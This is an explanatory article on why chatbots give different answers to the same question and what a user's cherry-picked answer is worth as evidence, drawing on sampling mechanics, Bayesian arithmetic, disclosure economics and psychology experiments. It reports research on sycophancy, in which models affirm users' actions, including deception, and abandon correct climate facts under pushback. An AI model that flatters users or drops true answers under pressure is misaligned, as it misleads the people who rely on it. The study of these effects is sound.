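# Asking a chatbot again until the answer suits, then citing it as authority

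## Why the same question gets different answers

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, compose their answers partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. A user who dislikes one answer can ask for another. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her sister was wrong to miss her engagement party for a work trip. The chatbot says no. She asks again, each time in a new conversation, and gets two more noes before a yes. She posts a screenshot of the yes in the family group chat and writes that even the AI agrees with her.

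A *draw* is one answer that a model generates to a question, and each fresh request is a *redraw*. The woman redrew until she got the answer she wanted, which is *stopping on agreement*. That yes is her *selected answer*. Her relatives are *third-party readers*, who see the yes but not the three noes. The *answer shares* are the fractions of fresh draws that give each substantive answer. Her four draws suggest shares of about three quarters no and one quarter yes, but so few draws give only a rough estimate.

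She asked again, selected an answer and cited it. Researchers who study how much models vary mostly send the same question many times and compare the replies. This shows what a user could get by asking again, but not how people choose among the answers or what they do with the one they choose.

### From a question to a draw

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It reads the tokens of the question and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This repeats until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

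Temperature is a setting that controls how far the lottery favours the leading tokens. The software divides every score by the temperature before it computes the probabilities. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>* and the temperature is *T*, the probability of that token is

p<sub>i</sub> = exp(z<sub>i</sub> / T) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(z<sub>j</sub> / T)

A model starting its answer might assign a score of 2 to "No" and 1 to "Yes", with every other token too unlikely to matter.

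| Temperature | Probability of "No" | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62% | 38% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% |

At a temperature of 1, this model answers yes about once in four draws, as in the sister's case. A low temperature makes the rarer answer rarer still, but only if the scores are far apart. With scores of 1.1 and 1.0, a temperature of 0.1 gives the same 73 to 27 split, because the split depends on the gap between the scores divided by the temperature.

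Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and chance affects that reasoning too. Romanov and Niederer, two biomedical researchers, give an example in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), a guide for life scientists. They asked ChatGPT-5 to count the references in a list. In one conversation it reasoned for under five seconds and answered 77. In a new conversation it reasoned for about 400 seconds and got the count right.

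At temperature zero, the software stops choosing at random and always takes the top-scoring token. The same question should then always produce the same answer, but sometimes it doesn't. One reason is that computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change a sum. A computer that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 gets 1,000, and if it adds another 4, it still has 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,010. Real chips keep many more digits, but the order of addition still affects the last of them. Rounding is only part of the explanation, according to *The Token Not Taken* (2026). Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the chip adds. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. These tiny differences matter when the two top scores nearly tie. As *How Much Determinism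 Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, a change in the last digit can then put a different token on top, and the rest of the answer follows from that token.

Engineers can remove this source of variation, but doing so slows the model down. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the routines so that batch size no longer affects the result. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that a small open model then produced 1,000 identical outputs in 1,000 runs, with a loss of about 61.5% in processing speed. Another team later reduced the loss to about 34%. Neither fix removes the deliberate randomness at higher temperatures.

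### Four ways to get another answer

A user who wants a different answer can regenerate the response, reword the question, push back within the conversation or switch to another model. Regenerating takes another sample from the same probabilities, while the other three methods change the probabilities.

A chatbot can answer the same question differently even when the preceding conversation is identical. *Demystifying the oracle* (Tufino, 2026) describes a teaching tool, built by the physics educator Eugenio Tufino, in which a model plays a short version of 20 Questions. The model is supposed to have a secret object in mind, but neither its instructions nor the system's memory contains one. After a game, the player can return to an earlier question and ask it again with exactly the same history. In one game with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the player had established that the object was man-made and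 then asked whether it was relatively small. Sixteen tries gave 14 yeses and 2 noes, with reasons to match. One yes described the object as compact enough to carry, while one no said such things were typically too large. The original game had continued from a yes and ended at a lamp. When the player continued from a no instead, the game ended at a car.

Neither answer was wrong, because there was no object to check it against. The game gives the model unusual freedom in how it answers. Tufino points out that answers about whether the object was man-made varied less, and that models usually converge on one solution to a standard physics exercise, where the rules of the problem allow little variation.

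*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of rewording by turning off the randomness in the models' output and varying only the phrasing. It tested 13 models on factual and mathematical questions, along with paraphrases that had been checked for meaning. Average accuracy typically moved by no more than 5%, but up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, and up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases drew conflicting answers. The models tested are older ones, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 along with versions of Llama and Qwen, so newer models may well be more consistent. Because a user asks one question rather than a whole benchmark, a stable average doesn't show that the answer they get is stable.

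Pushing back changes the answer in another way. When the woman replies that her sister surely was in the wrong, her objection becomes part of the text from which the model computes its next answer, and models tend to give in. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) defines it as excessive agreement or flattery and reports that, across 11 models, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, including in cases of deception or illegality. Even the first answer can therefore lean towards the user, before any pushback.

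On 16 November 2026, UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and science, and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a large test of how chatbots respond to pushback. The researchers took climate questions that 15 models had answered correctly and disputed the answers, first with simple disagreement, then with claims of expertise and finally with invented evidence (Global Issues, *AI gets climate science right*, 2026). Every model gave way on some answers, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first sign of disagreement, though the fall in accuracy suggests that the models abandoned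 about a third of all their correct answers.

Training can strengthen a chatbot's tendency to agree with users. Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs, according to the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026).

If regenerating the answer produces a yes, the model sometimes says yes without pressure. After the user objects, though, the model may say yes even if it almost never would have before. A screenshot of only the last message doesn't show how the user got the answer.

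The last way to get a different answer is to switch models. For *Ask Again*, Busch-Geertsema, Selby and Vollmer (2026) sent 200 questions that call for a list to the public web pages of ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. They asked each service every question 50 times from Germany and 50 times from the United States, collecting 60,000 answers in July 2026. In 94% of comparisons, two services' answers differed more from each other than either service's answers differed between reruns. Asked for three folk sports from the Indian state of Karnataka, ChatGPT and Gemini put Kambala first every time, while Perplexity never listed it and gave the same three other sports every time. On a question like this, asking one service repeatedly is unlikely to produce the answer that another gives on the first try.

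### What counts as a different answer

Two replies to the same question almost never match word for word, but most of the differences do not matter. Replies can differ in their wording, supporting detail or main answer. If two replies both say the sister was not wrong, one in a single line and the other in three paragraphs, only the wording differs. If one adds that she should have rung on the day, the detail differs too. An answer's share is the proportion of replies that give it as their main answer, regardless of wording or detail.

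*Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) includes examples from real advice. Two runs of Gemini 3.1 gave the same default file permissions for a Linux computer, but only one added stricter settings for private data. Two runs of Claude 4.7 contradicted each other on whether the HTTPS label makes a website safe. One said that HTTPS guarantees encryption and a check of the domain, and the other said that it guarantees only encryption. Both replies scored 9 or above for quality, and a reader who saw only one would have had no reason to suspect that the other run contradicted it.

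For questions with a fixed set of answers, consistency can be measured as the share of responses that give the most common answer. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) asks a model each question about values five times and calculates this share, which is 1 if all five answers match and 0.2 if all five differ. The question about the sister would score 0.75, since three of its four answers matched.

### How much recent models vary

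*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested how consistently eight models make yes-or-no judgments. Each model read posts from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and judged whether a given reply would change the poster's view. The researchers ran the experiment three times at a temperature of 0.1. GPT-5.5 gave the same verdict all three times on 89.8% of items. On the rest, it gave both a yes and a no, so a user could have got either answer by asking up to three times. The rate of matching verdicts was 94.5% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, 81.5% for GLM-4.7 and 58.5% for MiniMax-M2.5, compared with the 25% expected from coin tosses.

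Chen and colleagues also measured agreement between models using kappa, a statistic that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. GPT-5.5 scored 0.835 against its own reruns, while pairs of different models scored between 0.19 and 0.55. Here again, switching models is more likely to produce a different answer than asking the same model again.

Recent models seem more consistent when giving practical advice. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* covers 270 questions, each run ten times, and rates GPT 5.5 as consistent on 97.0% of them, Gemini 3.1 on 94.4% and Claude 4.7 on 92.2%. The standard is fairly lenient, however, because it only requires the ten answers to support one another on the whole, so a question can still pass if an occasional answer contradicts the rest.

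Lists vary much more. In the test by Busch-Geertsema and colleagues, two answers from the same service to the same question named a different first item 32% of the time. The questions covered health, facts, science, products and local matters, but topic, service and country together explained less than 5% of the differences in stability. The individual question explained about two thirds. Answers were steadier for objective questions than for subjective ones, and steadier for questions the researchers wrote than for those from existing collections, which suggests that tests on purpose-written questions understate the variation users see. The type of task matters too. *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026) reports that, across eight runs of DeepSeek on one scientific paper, the similarity of answers was 0.921 for factual questions, such as the publication reference,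 and 0.750 for descriptive ones.

A small experiment by Romanov and Niederer shows the effects of both repeating a question and rewording it. They joined the introduction of an article on shape-memory alloys to the results and conclusion of an article on hydrogel sensors, and gave the combined text to nine models. They asked either how the parts were connected, which presumes a connection, or whether the text flowed naturally and anything stood out. Each question was put to each model in five separate conversations. The table shows, for each question, how many of the five conversations had the model noticing that the parts did not belong together.

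| Model | Asked how the parts connect | Asked whether anything stands out |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-Plus, Claude Opus 4.6, ChatGPT-5.4 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, GLM5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| ChatGPT-5.3-Instant | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

Someone who wanted to hear that the composite was sound could have got that answer from Gemini 3.1 Pro by asking the first question a few times. None of the five answers to the second question called it sound, but five is a small sample. A model that notices the problem only half the time will still notice it in all five answers about once in every 32 sets of five.

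### Steady answers can be wrong

Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave the same wrong answer to the first question every time. Asking a model the same question repeatedly shows how it spreads its probability over the possible answers. If training has put nearly all of that probability on a false answer, the model will repeat it nearly every time, and asking again is unlikely to expose the error.

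Consistency is some evidence that an answer is correct. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) finds that consistent behaviour went with correct answers for all four AI agents tested. Most of the tasks were easy, though, and on the hard ones the relationship reversed for three of the four agents under one scoring method. Some agents repeatedly gave the same wrong answer.

A model can give different answers to the same question without making an error. A question about good board games has many right answers, so a model that names a different game each time may be right every time. The question about the sister may be similar. Reasonable people would disagree about it, and a model whose answers split three to one could be reflecting that disagreement.

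Asking again is often harmless. Someone who asks for five versions of a wedding toast and reads out the funniest has misled nobody. Romanov and Niederer recommend trying a failed prompt again in a new conversation, since the model may have made a mistake early on. They also recommend asking several times and taking the majority answer. In their experiment, the majority answer was right for six of the nine models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A programmer can ask for new versions of a piece of code until one passes its tests, using the tests to choose which version to keep.

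## What an answer chosen from several tries is worth as evidence

The woman who asked about her sister got her yes on the fourth draw. How long such a search takes depends on the answer's share. If a fraction *p* of draws give the wanted answer, one draw misses it with probability 1 − p, and *k* independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The chance of getting the wanted answer at least once is therefore

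1 − (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>

| Share of the wanted answer | 1 draw | 3 draws | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 88% |
| 25% | 25% | 58% | 76% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.99% |

If a chatbot gives a particular answer with probability *p*, a user needs an average of 1/*p* tries to get it. An answer it gives a quarter of the time takes four tries on average, and one it gives one time in twenty takes twenty, which is a few minutes of pressing the regenerate button. The formula assumes the same model and wording each time, since rewording the question or arguing with the chatbot changes *p*.

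This arithmetic is about the repeated asking. Working out what a third-party reader should conclude from the result takes a separate calculation, which requires a claim that is either true or false. A judgment about the sister's conduct may not be that kind of claim.

### What the reader should believe

A tenant tells a landlord that the law required 30 days' notice of a rent increase. Neither has looked it up, and the landlord thinks there is a 50% chance that the tenant is right. The tenant then sends a screenshot of a chatbot saying yes. Suppose this chatbot says yes 80% of the time if the claim is true and 20% of the time if it is false.

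The screenshot's weight as evidence is its likelihood ratio, the probability of seeing it if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. The landlord multiplies the odds by this ratio. If the tenant asked once, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so odds of 1 to 1 become 4 to 1, and the landlord's belief in the claim rises from 50% to 80%.

Suppose the tenant was ready to ask up to ten times and send the first yes. The landlord then learns only that ten tries would produce at least one yes. That is almost certain if the claim is true, but the probability is still 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%, if the claim is false. The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.12, so the landlord's belief in the claim should rise to about 53%.

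The evidence changes again if the landlord finds out which try produced the yes. A yes on the second try means the first answer was no. The probability of a no and then a yes is 0.2 × 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.8 × 0.2 if it is false. These are equal, so the two answers cancel out. Each further no divides the odds that the claim is true by four.

| What the landlord knows | Likelihood ratio | Belief, starting from 50% |
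|---|---|---|
| The tenant asked once and got a yes | 4 | 80% |
| At least one yes in two draws | 2.67 | 73% |
| At least one yes in five draws | 1.49 | 60% |
| At least one yes in ten draws | 1.12 | 53% |
| The first yes came on the second draw | 1 | 50% |
| The first yes came on the third draw | 0.25 | 20% |
| The first yes came on the fourth draw | 0.06 | 6% |

The screenshot is identical in every row, but its value as evidence depends on the number of tries. A landlord who doesn't know that number can't tell whether the screenshot supports the tenant or counts against them.

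Redrawing until the answer suits is misleading only if the person hides the other draws, though. If the tenant sends two noes and a yes, the ratio is 0.25 whether the tenant had planned three draws or stopped because the third one pleased them, since the landlord sees everything the chatbot produced either way.

### Ten draws are not ten advisers

The ten answers in the example all come from one model, so they share its tendency, whether that tendency is right or wrong. The example instead assumes that the answers are independent of one another once the truth is fixed, as if the tenant had consulted ten advisers who had each studied the matter separately.

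A small change to the example shows how much this matters. Suppose the model gives the right answer in 90% of draws on seven questions in eight, but in only 10% of draws on the eighth. Across all questions, a single draw is still right 80% of the time, as before.

| What the landlord knows | Ratio if draws are independent | Ratio if the model has a fixed lean |
|---|---|---|
| One yes from one draw | 4 | 4 |
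| Ten yeses from ten draws | about 1 million | 7 |
| At least one yes in ten draws | 1.12 | 1.38 |
| The first yes came on the third draw | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Ten yeses in a row should make the landlord almost certain that yes is correct if the answers are independent. But if the model has a fixed lean toward one answer, and an 87.5% chance of leaning the right way, ten yeses should raise the landlord's confidence only to that level. A thousand would do no better, because they would only show which way the model leans.

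The fixed lean also makes selection slightly less harmful, since a lone yes in ten draws now has a ratio of 1.38. Selection does the most harm when the model's answers to the same question vary. If the model always gave the same answer to a given question, the tenant couldn't select at all, and a yes would keep its ratio of 4 however often the tenant had asked.

Experiments confirm that a model's mistakes tend to repeat. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open model that can run with or without written reasoning, on five sets of questions. The study measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. On 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's wrong answers matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it. On difficult multiple-choice science questions, the figure rose from 65% to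 77%. Reasoning raised the figure for both model sizes on all five sets.

Reasoning models are not worse sources for this, because they made fewer mistakes, although the remaining ones were harder to expose by asking again. On average, reasoning cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the tries were right from 37% to 14%.

Althoubi also describes earlier work in which agreement was a poor guide to whether an answer was right. Tan and colleagues drew fifteen answers per question and found cases where all fifteen gave the same wrong answer. These cases were no rarer in larger models. Ding found that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the science questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed. GPT-4.1 is now an old model and the data came from students' coursework, so the exact figure deserves little trust.

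### What a majority vote can fix

Romanov and Niederer recommend taking the majority answer, a method researchers call self-consistency, which removes occasional errors. If there are two possible answers and the chatbot gives the right one 60% of the time, the majority answer from nine tries will be right 73% of the time. If the chatbot is right 80% of the time, that rises to 98%.

Taking a majority vote over several draws also makes it harder to select a preferred answer. If a chatbot gives the yes a user wants in a quarter of its draws, one draw produces it 25% of the time, but a vote over nine draws produces it only 5% of the time. A user who fixes the number of draws beforehand and reports the vote has much less room to choose. Rerunning the vote until it gives the wanted answer removes this protection, although getting that answer takes longer than it would with single draws.

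Taking a majority vote over several tries makes a right answer less likely when the model favors a wrong one. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time, a vote over nine tries returns it only 27% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured how often this happens on 198 graduate-level science questions, with 64 tries per question from each of two small models. Voting lowered the chance of a right answer on 57% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and on 66% for Llama-3-8B. Average accuracy still rose by three or four percentage points, because a few questions improved a great deal. A user with one question can't tell whether voting will help or hurt. Where the answers agreed most, the majority answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen and 28.6% for Llama. Both models are far weaker than current chatbots and the questions were chosen to be hard, so voting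 should backfire less often in everyday use.

A stronger model can have the same trouble. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Gemini on questions about what a film clip implies but doesn't show. A majority vote over three runs scored 77.4, while a single ordinary call scored 78.5. The runs made the same misreadings, such as counting a character twice for appearing in two shots, so the vote kept the mistakes.

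Consulting several different models doesn't solve the problem. Although they don't share one set of probabilities, they learn from similar text and make similar mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put multiple-choice legal questions to 15 models, and the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, so somebody who asked all 15 would nearly always have seen it, but would still have had to work out which answer it was.

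A user who keeps asking until the chatbot agrees sometimes keeps an answer that differs from the majority. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls replacing the majority answer with another an override. An override is a rescue if it turns a wrong answer into a right one, and a regression if it does the reverse. The paper applies these terms to automatic methods, such as further reasoning or running a program, but they fit people as well. Knowing the subject makes a rescue more likely than a regression, but wanting an answer to be true does not. A nurse who sees an implausible dose and asks again may well be rescuing the answer, but then the evidence for the final dose is largely the nurse's own knowledge, and citing the chatbot credits the wrong source.

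### When a reader can allow for selection

Economists have long studied people who gather evidence in private and show only what helps them. They built their models for drug trials, lobbying and academic papers, so applying the models to chatbots takes some care. They mainly ask whether a reader who expects this selection can correct for it.

A reader can sometimes work out which answers were left out. Suppose the landlord knows that the tenant asked the chatbot exactly ten times and could send any of the answers. If the tenant sends six yeses, the landlord will conclude that the other four were noes, because the tenant would have sent any other yes, so hiding them achieves nothing. Economists call this unravelling. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) extends the argument to readers who can't observe how much research the sender did. In that case, the sender does more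 research than if the reader could watch, and discloses all of it. The extra research may benefit society, so a rule that forces disclosure can do harm.

Unravelling works in Henry's model because the sender decides on the amount of research in advance and sticks to it, so the reader can work out how much there must have been. Felgenhauer and Schulte drop that assumption in *Strategic Private Experimentation* (2014). Their sender looks at each result before deciding whether to try again, much like someone with a regenerate button. The reader may then fully understand the sender's plan and still not know how many tries it took, so unravelling fails.

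One of their examples is a girl who wants to go to a party and tells her parents that Ann and Susan are allowed to go. The parents can call to confirm this, but they can't find out how many other friends she asked first.

In the formal model, a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each try gives a correct signal with probability *p*, which is more than one half. Each try lowers the sender's payoff by *c*, and persuading the reader raises it by *U*. The sender can hide results but can't forge them. The evidence a sender manages to assemble is still informative and can persuade, because senders with false claims are more likely to give up. They keep getting bad results, grow pessimistic and stop before their losses from trying exceed the gain from success.

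How informative a favourable signal is depends on how much the sender gains by persuading the reader. Suppose each signal is right seven times in eight. If persuading the reader is worth four times the cost of a try, the sender gives up after one failure, and a favourable signal raises the reader's belief to 87.5%. If it is worth six times the cost, the sender tries again if the first try fails, and a favourable signal raises belief only to about 81%. At eight times the cost or more, the sender never gives up, so one favourable signal is worthless as evidence, since the sender would eventually have got one whether or not the claim was true. For this reason, Felgenhauer and Schulte observe, a small group of environmentalists can be more persuasive than a big firm with the same evidence.

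The tenant's chatbot is right 80% of the time, so if the tenant's claim is false, getting a yes takes five tries on average. If winning the argument is worth the effort of at least five tries, the tenant will keep asking until a yes appears. The landlord could ask for more than one yes. But if winning is worth 100 tries, even 20 yeses would not be enough, because collecting them for a false claim would take 100 tries on average, and the tenant would be willing to make them. When trying again takes no effort, no amount of favourable evidence can persuade the landlord. In the model, a limit on how much the tenant can present makes matters worse, because the landlord can't respond by demanding more, and a screenshot of one answer is about as tight as such a limit could be.

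Asking a chatbot again takes almost no effort, so this result comes close to describing ordinary chatbot use. It doesn't fully apply, because it assumes that each answer is an independent signal. A chatbot with a fixed tendency may never give the wanted answer to some questions, however often the user asks. A yes chosen from several tries therefore shows at least that the model can say yes, which is slightly more likely if the claim is true.

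Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018), in *Strategic Sample Selection*, find that selection can help a reader who knows the number of tries. Suppose a car owner asks a chatbot ten times what a used car is worth and shows a buyer the highest figure. If the figures scatter around the model's central estimate in a bell curve with a standard deviation of $500, the highest of ten will on average be about $770 above the centre. A buyer who knows that it is the highest of ten can subtract $770. The highest of ten also varies less than a single figure, with a standard deviation of about $290, so the buyer can infer the central estimate more accurately than from a single unselected figure.

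Whether selection from a known number of tries helps or hurts the reader depends on how the figures scatter. It always helps if they follow a bell curve and always hurts if they follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail. The Gumbel distribution lies between the two. Picking the best of *k* tries from it raises the figure by log *k* in the distribution's own units and changes nothing else, so a reader who subtracts that amount is exactly as well off as with a single try. In every case the correction recovers the model's estimate, not the car's true value.

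A bare yes or no contains no number to adjust by subtraction. The landlord who knows the chatbot was asked ten times can avoid being misled by lowering the likelihood ratio from 4 to 1.12, but this doesn't recover the information in the other nine answers or make the screenshot useful.

Not knowing the number of tries usually makes the reader even worse off. In the Gumbel case, Di Tillio and colleagues prove that any uncertainty about this number leaves the reader worse off than with either a random draw or a selection of known size. This uncertainty also hurts honest senders. If the landlord thinks that half of all tenants ask once and half ask up to ten times, a yes has a ratio of about 1.65 and raises belief to 62%, even when it comes from a tenant who asked once and whose yes deserved 80%.

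*Persuasion Bias in Science* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2017) describes a case in which selective reporting leaves both the researcher and the evaluator worse off. The researcher tests a treatment in Milan and in Copenhagen and reports only the better result. In the paper's numerical example, the best possible result from a single honest trial would bring the expected benefit of the treatment to 0.75. When the evaluator knows that the researcher picked the better of two trials, the same result brings it to only 0.71. An evaluator who needs, say, 0.73 before approving would have approved after that result from the honest trial, but never approves when the researcher selects. Both would gain from a rule that prevents the selection.

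All this assumes a reader who expects selection. A reader who takes every screenshot at face value isn't always worse off for it. If the tenant takes two tries instead of one, the chance of a yes rises from 80% to 96% when the claim is true and from 20% to 36% when it is false. The landlord wrongly rejects fewer true claims and wrongly accepts more false ones, by 16 percentage points each, so if the two mistakes are equally bad, the landlord is no better or worse off. Di Tillio and colleagues prove a similar result for the best of two tries with symmetric noise. With many more tries, the landlord does worse. Ten tries raise the chance of a yes to 89% when the claim is false, while the chance when it is true can rise by at most 20 points.

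Real readers seem to correct for selection less well than the theory predicts. In a laboratory game of this kind, reported in *Persuasion Bias in Science* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2019), participants playing the researcher selected their samples much as predicted, but those playing the evaluator departed significantly from the predictions. The participants were judging samples, not chatbot answers, but the result gives some reason to doubt that readers of a screenshot will make the right correction unprompted.

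### Answers that can be checked

The number of tries doesn't matter if the reader can test the answer directly. A proof that a computer has checked line by line is as good on the hundredth try as on the first. The checker doesn't pass invalid proofs, so the evidence comes entirely from the check, and the 99 failed tries show only that the proof was hard to find. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the claim in question, however many tries the proof took.

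When answers can be reliably checked, asking again until one passes can work far better than taking the most common answer. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems. On many of them, the right answer appeared too rarely to win a majority vote, but a reliable checker would have found it.

Code that passes its tests comes close to this, but only if the tests are good. Suppose a model writes a correct program with probability *a*, correct programs always pass, and wrong ones pass with probability *f*. A program that passes is then correct with probability

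a / (a + (1 − a) f)

If tests let through 5% of wrong programs, a program that passes is 95% likely to be correct when the model solves the problem in half its draws, but only 17% likely when it solves it in one draw in a hundred. The number of draws matters only indirectly, as evidence of how often the model succeeds. Users seldom know that rate, and a long run of failures suggests that it is low. A pass on the hundredth try therefore deserves more suspicion than a pass on the first, unless the tests let through almost no wrong programs.

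Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, examined this on two standard sets of programming tasks whose tests cover little. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed. Because trying again doesn't make the tests stricter, no number of tries could make a weak model as accurate as a sufficiently strong one. When they penalized wrong programs that passed, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

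The check has to establish whether the claim itself is true. The girl's parents can verify that Ann and Susan are allowed to go and still not know whether the party is safe. The landlord can verify that the screenshot is genuine, but that proves only that the chatbot once gave that answer. But if the answer cites a section of the tenancy law, the landlord can read that section, and if it does require 30 days' notice, it doesn't matter how many times the tenant had to ask.

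## Experiments on asking again and on deferring to the answer

Experiments are needed to find out whether real people keep asking until they get a yes, as the hypothetical tenant in the arithmetic does. Psychologists have studied for decades how people respond to unwelcome results, mostly with medical tests, coins and dice, and that work bears on asking again and selecting among the answers. Newer experiments with chatbots bear on *deference*, which is adopting an answer because the chatbot gave it.

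### Checking twice when the news is bad

The psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Each person put a drop of saliva on a paper strip and watched for it to turn green. Some believed green meant they had the deficiency, and others that it meant they were healthy. The strip was plain paper that never changed colour. According to the psychologist Dan Gilbert, quoted in Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, people who hoped for green waited much longer before accepting the result. Ditto and Lopez also found that people with the unwelcome result were more likely to run the test again and rated it less accurate.

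In a companion experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with information about him, most of it unfavorable, and could stop as soon as they had made up their minds. Those who liked the student kept turning over cards in search of something good, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

Someone who tests a second time is doing what the woman did when she asked the chatbot again after it said her sister was not wrong. But the strip could never turn green, so testing again never got anyone the result they wanted, whereas asking a chatbot again often does. The people in the experiment were also worried about their own health and had no one to persuade.

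People can also have an innocent reason to retest bad news. Gesiarz, Cahill and Sharot point out in *Evidence accumulation is biased by motivation* (2019) that a dire diagnosis is often rare, so a patient may doubt it because it is unlikely and not because it is unwelcome. Suppose 1% of people have a disease and a test is right 95% of the time, whether or not the person has it. Someone who tests positive still has only a 16% chance of having the disease, while someone who tests negative has a 0.05% chance, so it makes sense to retest only the positives. The same reasoning applies to the nurse who asks a chatbot again about an implausible dose.

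Gesiarz and colleagues designed a game in which the answer players wanted was no more likely to be true than the one they didn't want. Each of 84 players watched telephones and televisions pass along a conveyor belt for as long as they liked, then judged whether they were in a telephone factory, which made mostly telephones, or a television factory, which made mostly televisions. They earned points for a right judgment and lost points for a wrong one. Each player had also "invested" in one kind of factory, and received a bonus for being in that kind or a penalty for being in the other. This bonus or penalty did not depend on their answer, so wishful thinking could not earn them anything.

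The players still judged 53.7% of the factories to be the kind they had invested in, more than the true share. They watched fewer items before reaching that conclusion and accepted weaker evidence for it. They mistook unwelcome factories for welcome ones 31% of the time and made the opposite mistake 25% of the time. A second experiment with 92 people gave the same pattern.

To explain this, Gesiarz and colleagues fitted a model in which evidence moves a running tally towards one of two boundaries, and the player answers when the tally reaches one. In the version that fitted best, the tally started slightly closer to the welcome conclusion (0.512, where 0.5 is neutral), and welcome evidence moved it further than unwelcome evidence did. More evidence can offset the biased starting point, but it can't correct the extra weight given to welcome evidence. If chatbot users weigh evidence the same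 way, showing them more answers from the chatbot won't necessarily correct their conclusions.

The bias in this game is much milder than stopping on agreement, because the players only settled a little sooner for the answer they wanted and did not hold out for it. Even a mild bias like this changes how strong a screenshot is as evidence. Suppose the tenant accepts a first yes, but after a first no asks once more and goes with the second answer. A yes then means only that at least one of two draws was a yes, which lowers its likelihood ratio from 4 to 2.67. A no from the same tenant is stronger evidence than usual, because it took two noes in a row, which are 16 times as likely if the claim is false. The tenant may feel careful rather than dishonest, because they double-checked the answer that looked wrong.

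The game also differs from chatbot use in that each additional telephone or television is new evidence about the factory, whereas a model's repeated answers share the same bias.

### Reporting the best of several results

People who want a particular result can also use a procedure that looks fair to disguise their own choice. Batson and colleagues (1997), in *In a Very Different Voice*, asked students to divide two tasks between themselves and another participant. One task offered raffle tickets, and the other was dull and offered nothing. The instructions suggested that a coin flip might be the fairest way to decide, and the researchers supplied a coin. Ten of the 20 students flipped it, alone in a room, and nine of those ten gave themselves the better task. If the coin had decided, at least nine of the ten would have got the better task only about 1% of the time.

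The experiment doesn't show what the students did with the coin. Some may have flipped it again, and others may have decided only afterwards which side stood for whom. Either way, they could truthfully say that they had flipped a coin, just as someone who posts a chatbot's yes can truthfully say that they asked an AI, and a listener will assume that the procedure settled the result. The comparison is imperfect because a coin is useful for being impartial and knowing nothing, whereas the woman's relatives may take the chatbot's yes as informed judgment. The sample of ten coin-flippers is also very small.

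Shalvi and colleagues (2011), in *Justified Ethicality*, studied a situation closer to choosing the answer that suits from several. Participants privately rolled a die under a cup and earned more money the higher the number they reported. Only the first roll counted, but participants then rolled again to check that the die was fair. The researchers could not tell whether any individual lied, so they compared the group's reports with the expected pattern. An honest group reports a six about 17% of the time, and a group that reports the best of three rolls does so about 42% of the time. The reports resembled the best of three. Participants lied less when they could roll only once. People also thought a lie less unethical if the reported number had come up on one of the later rolls.

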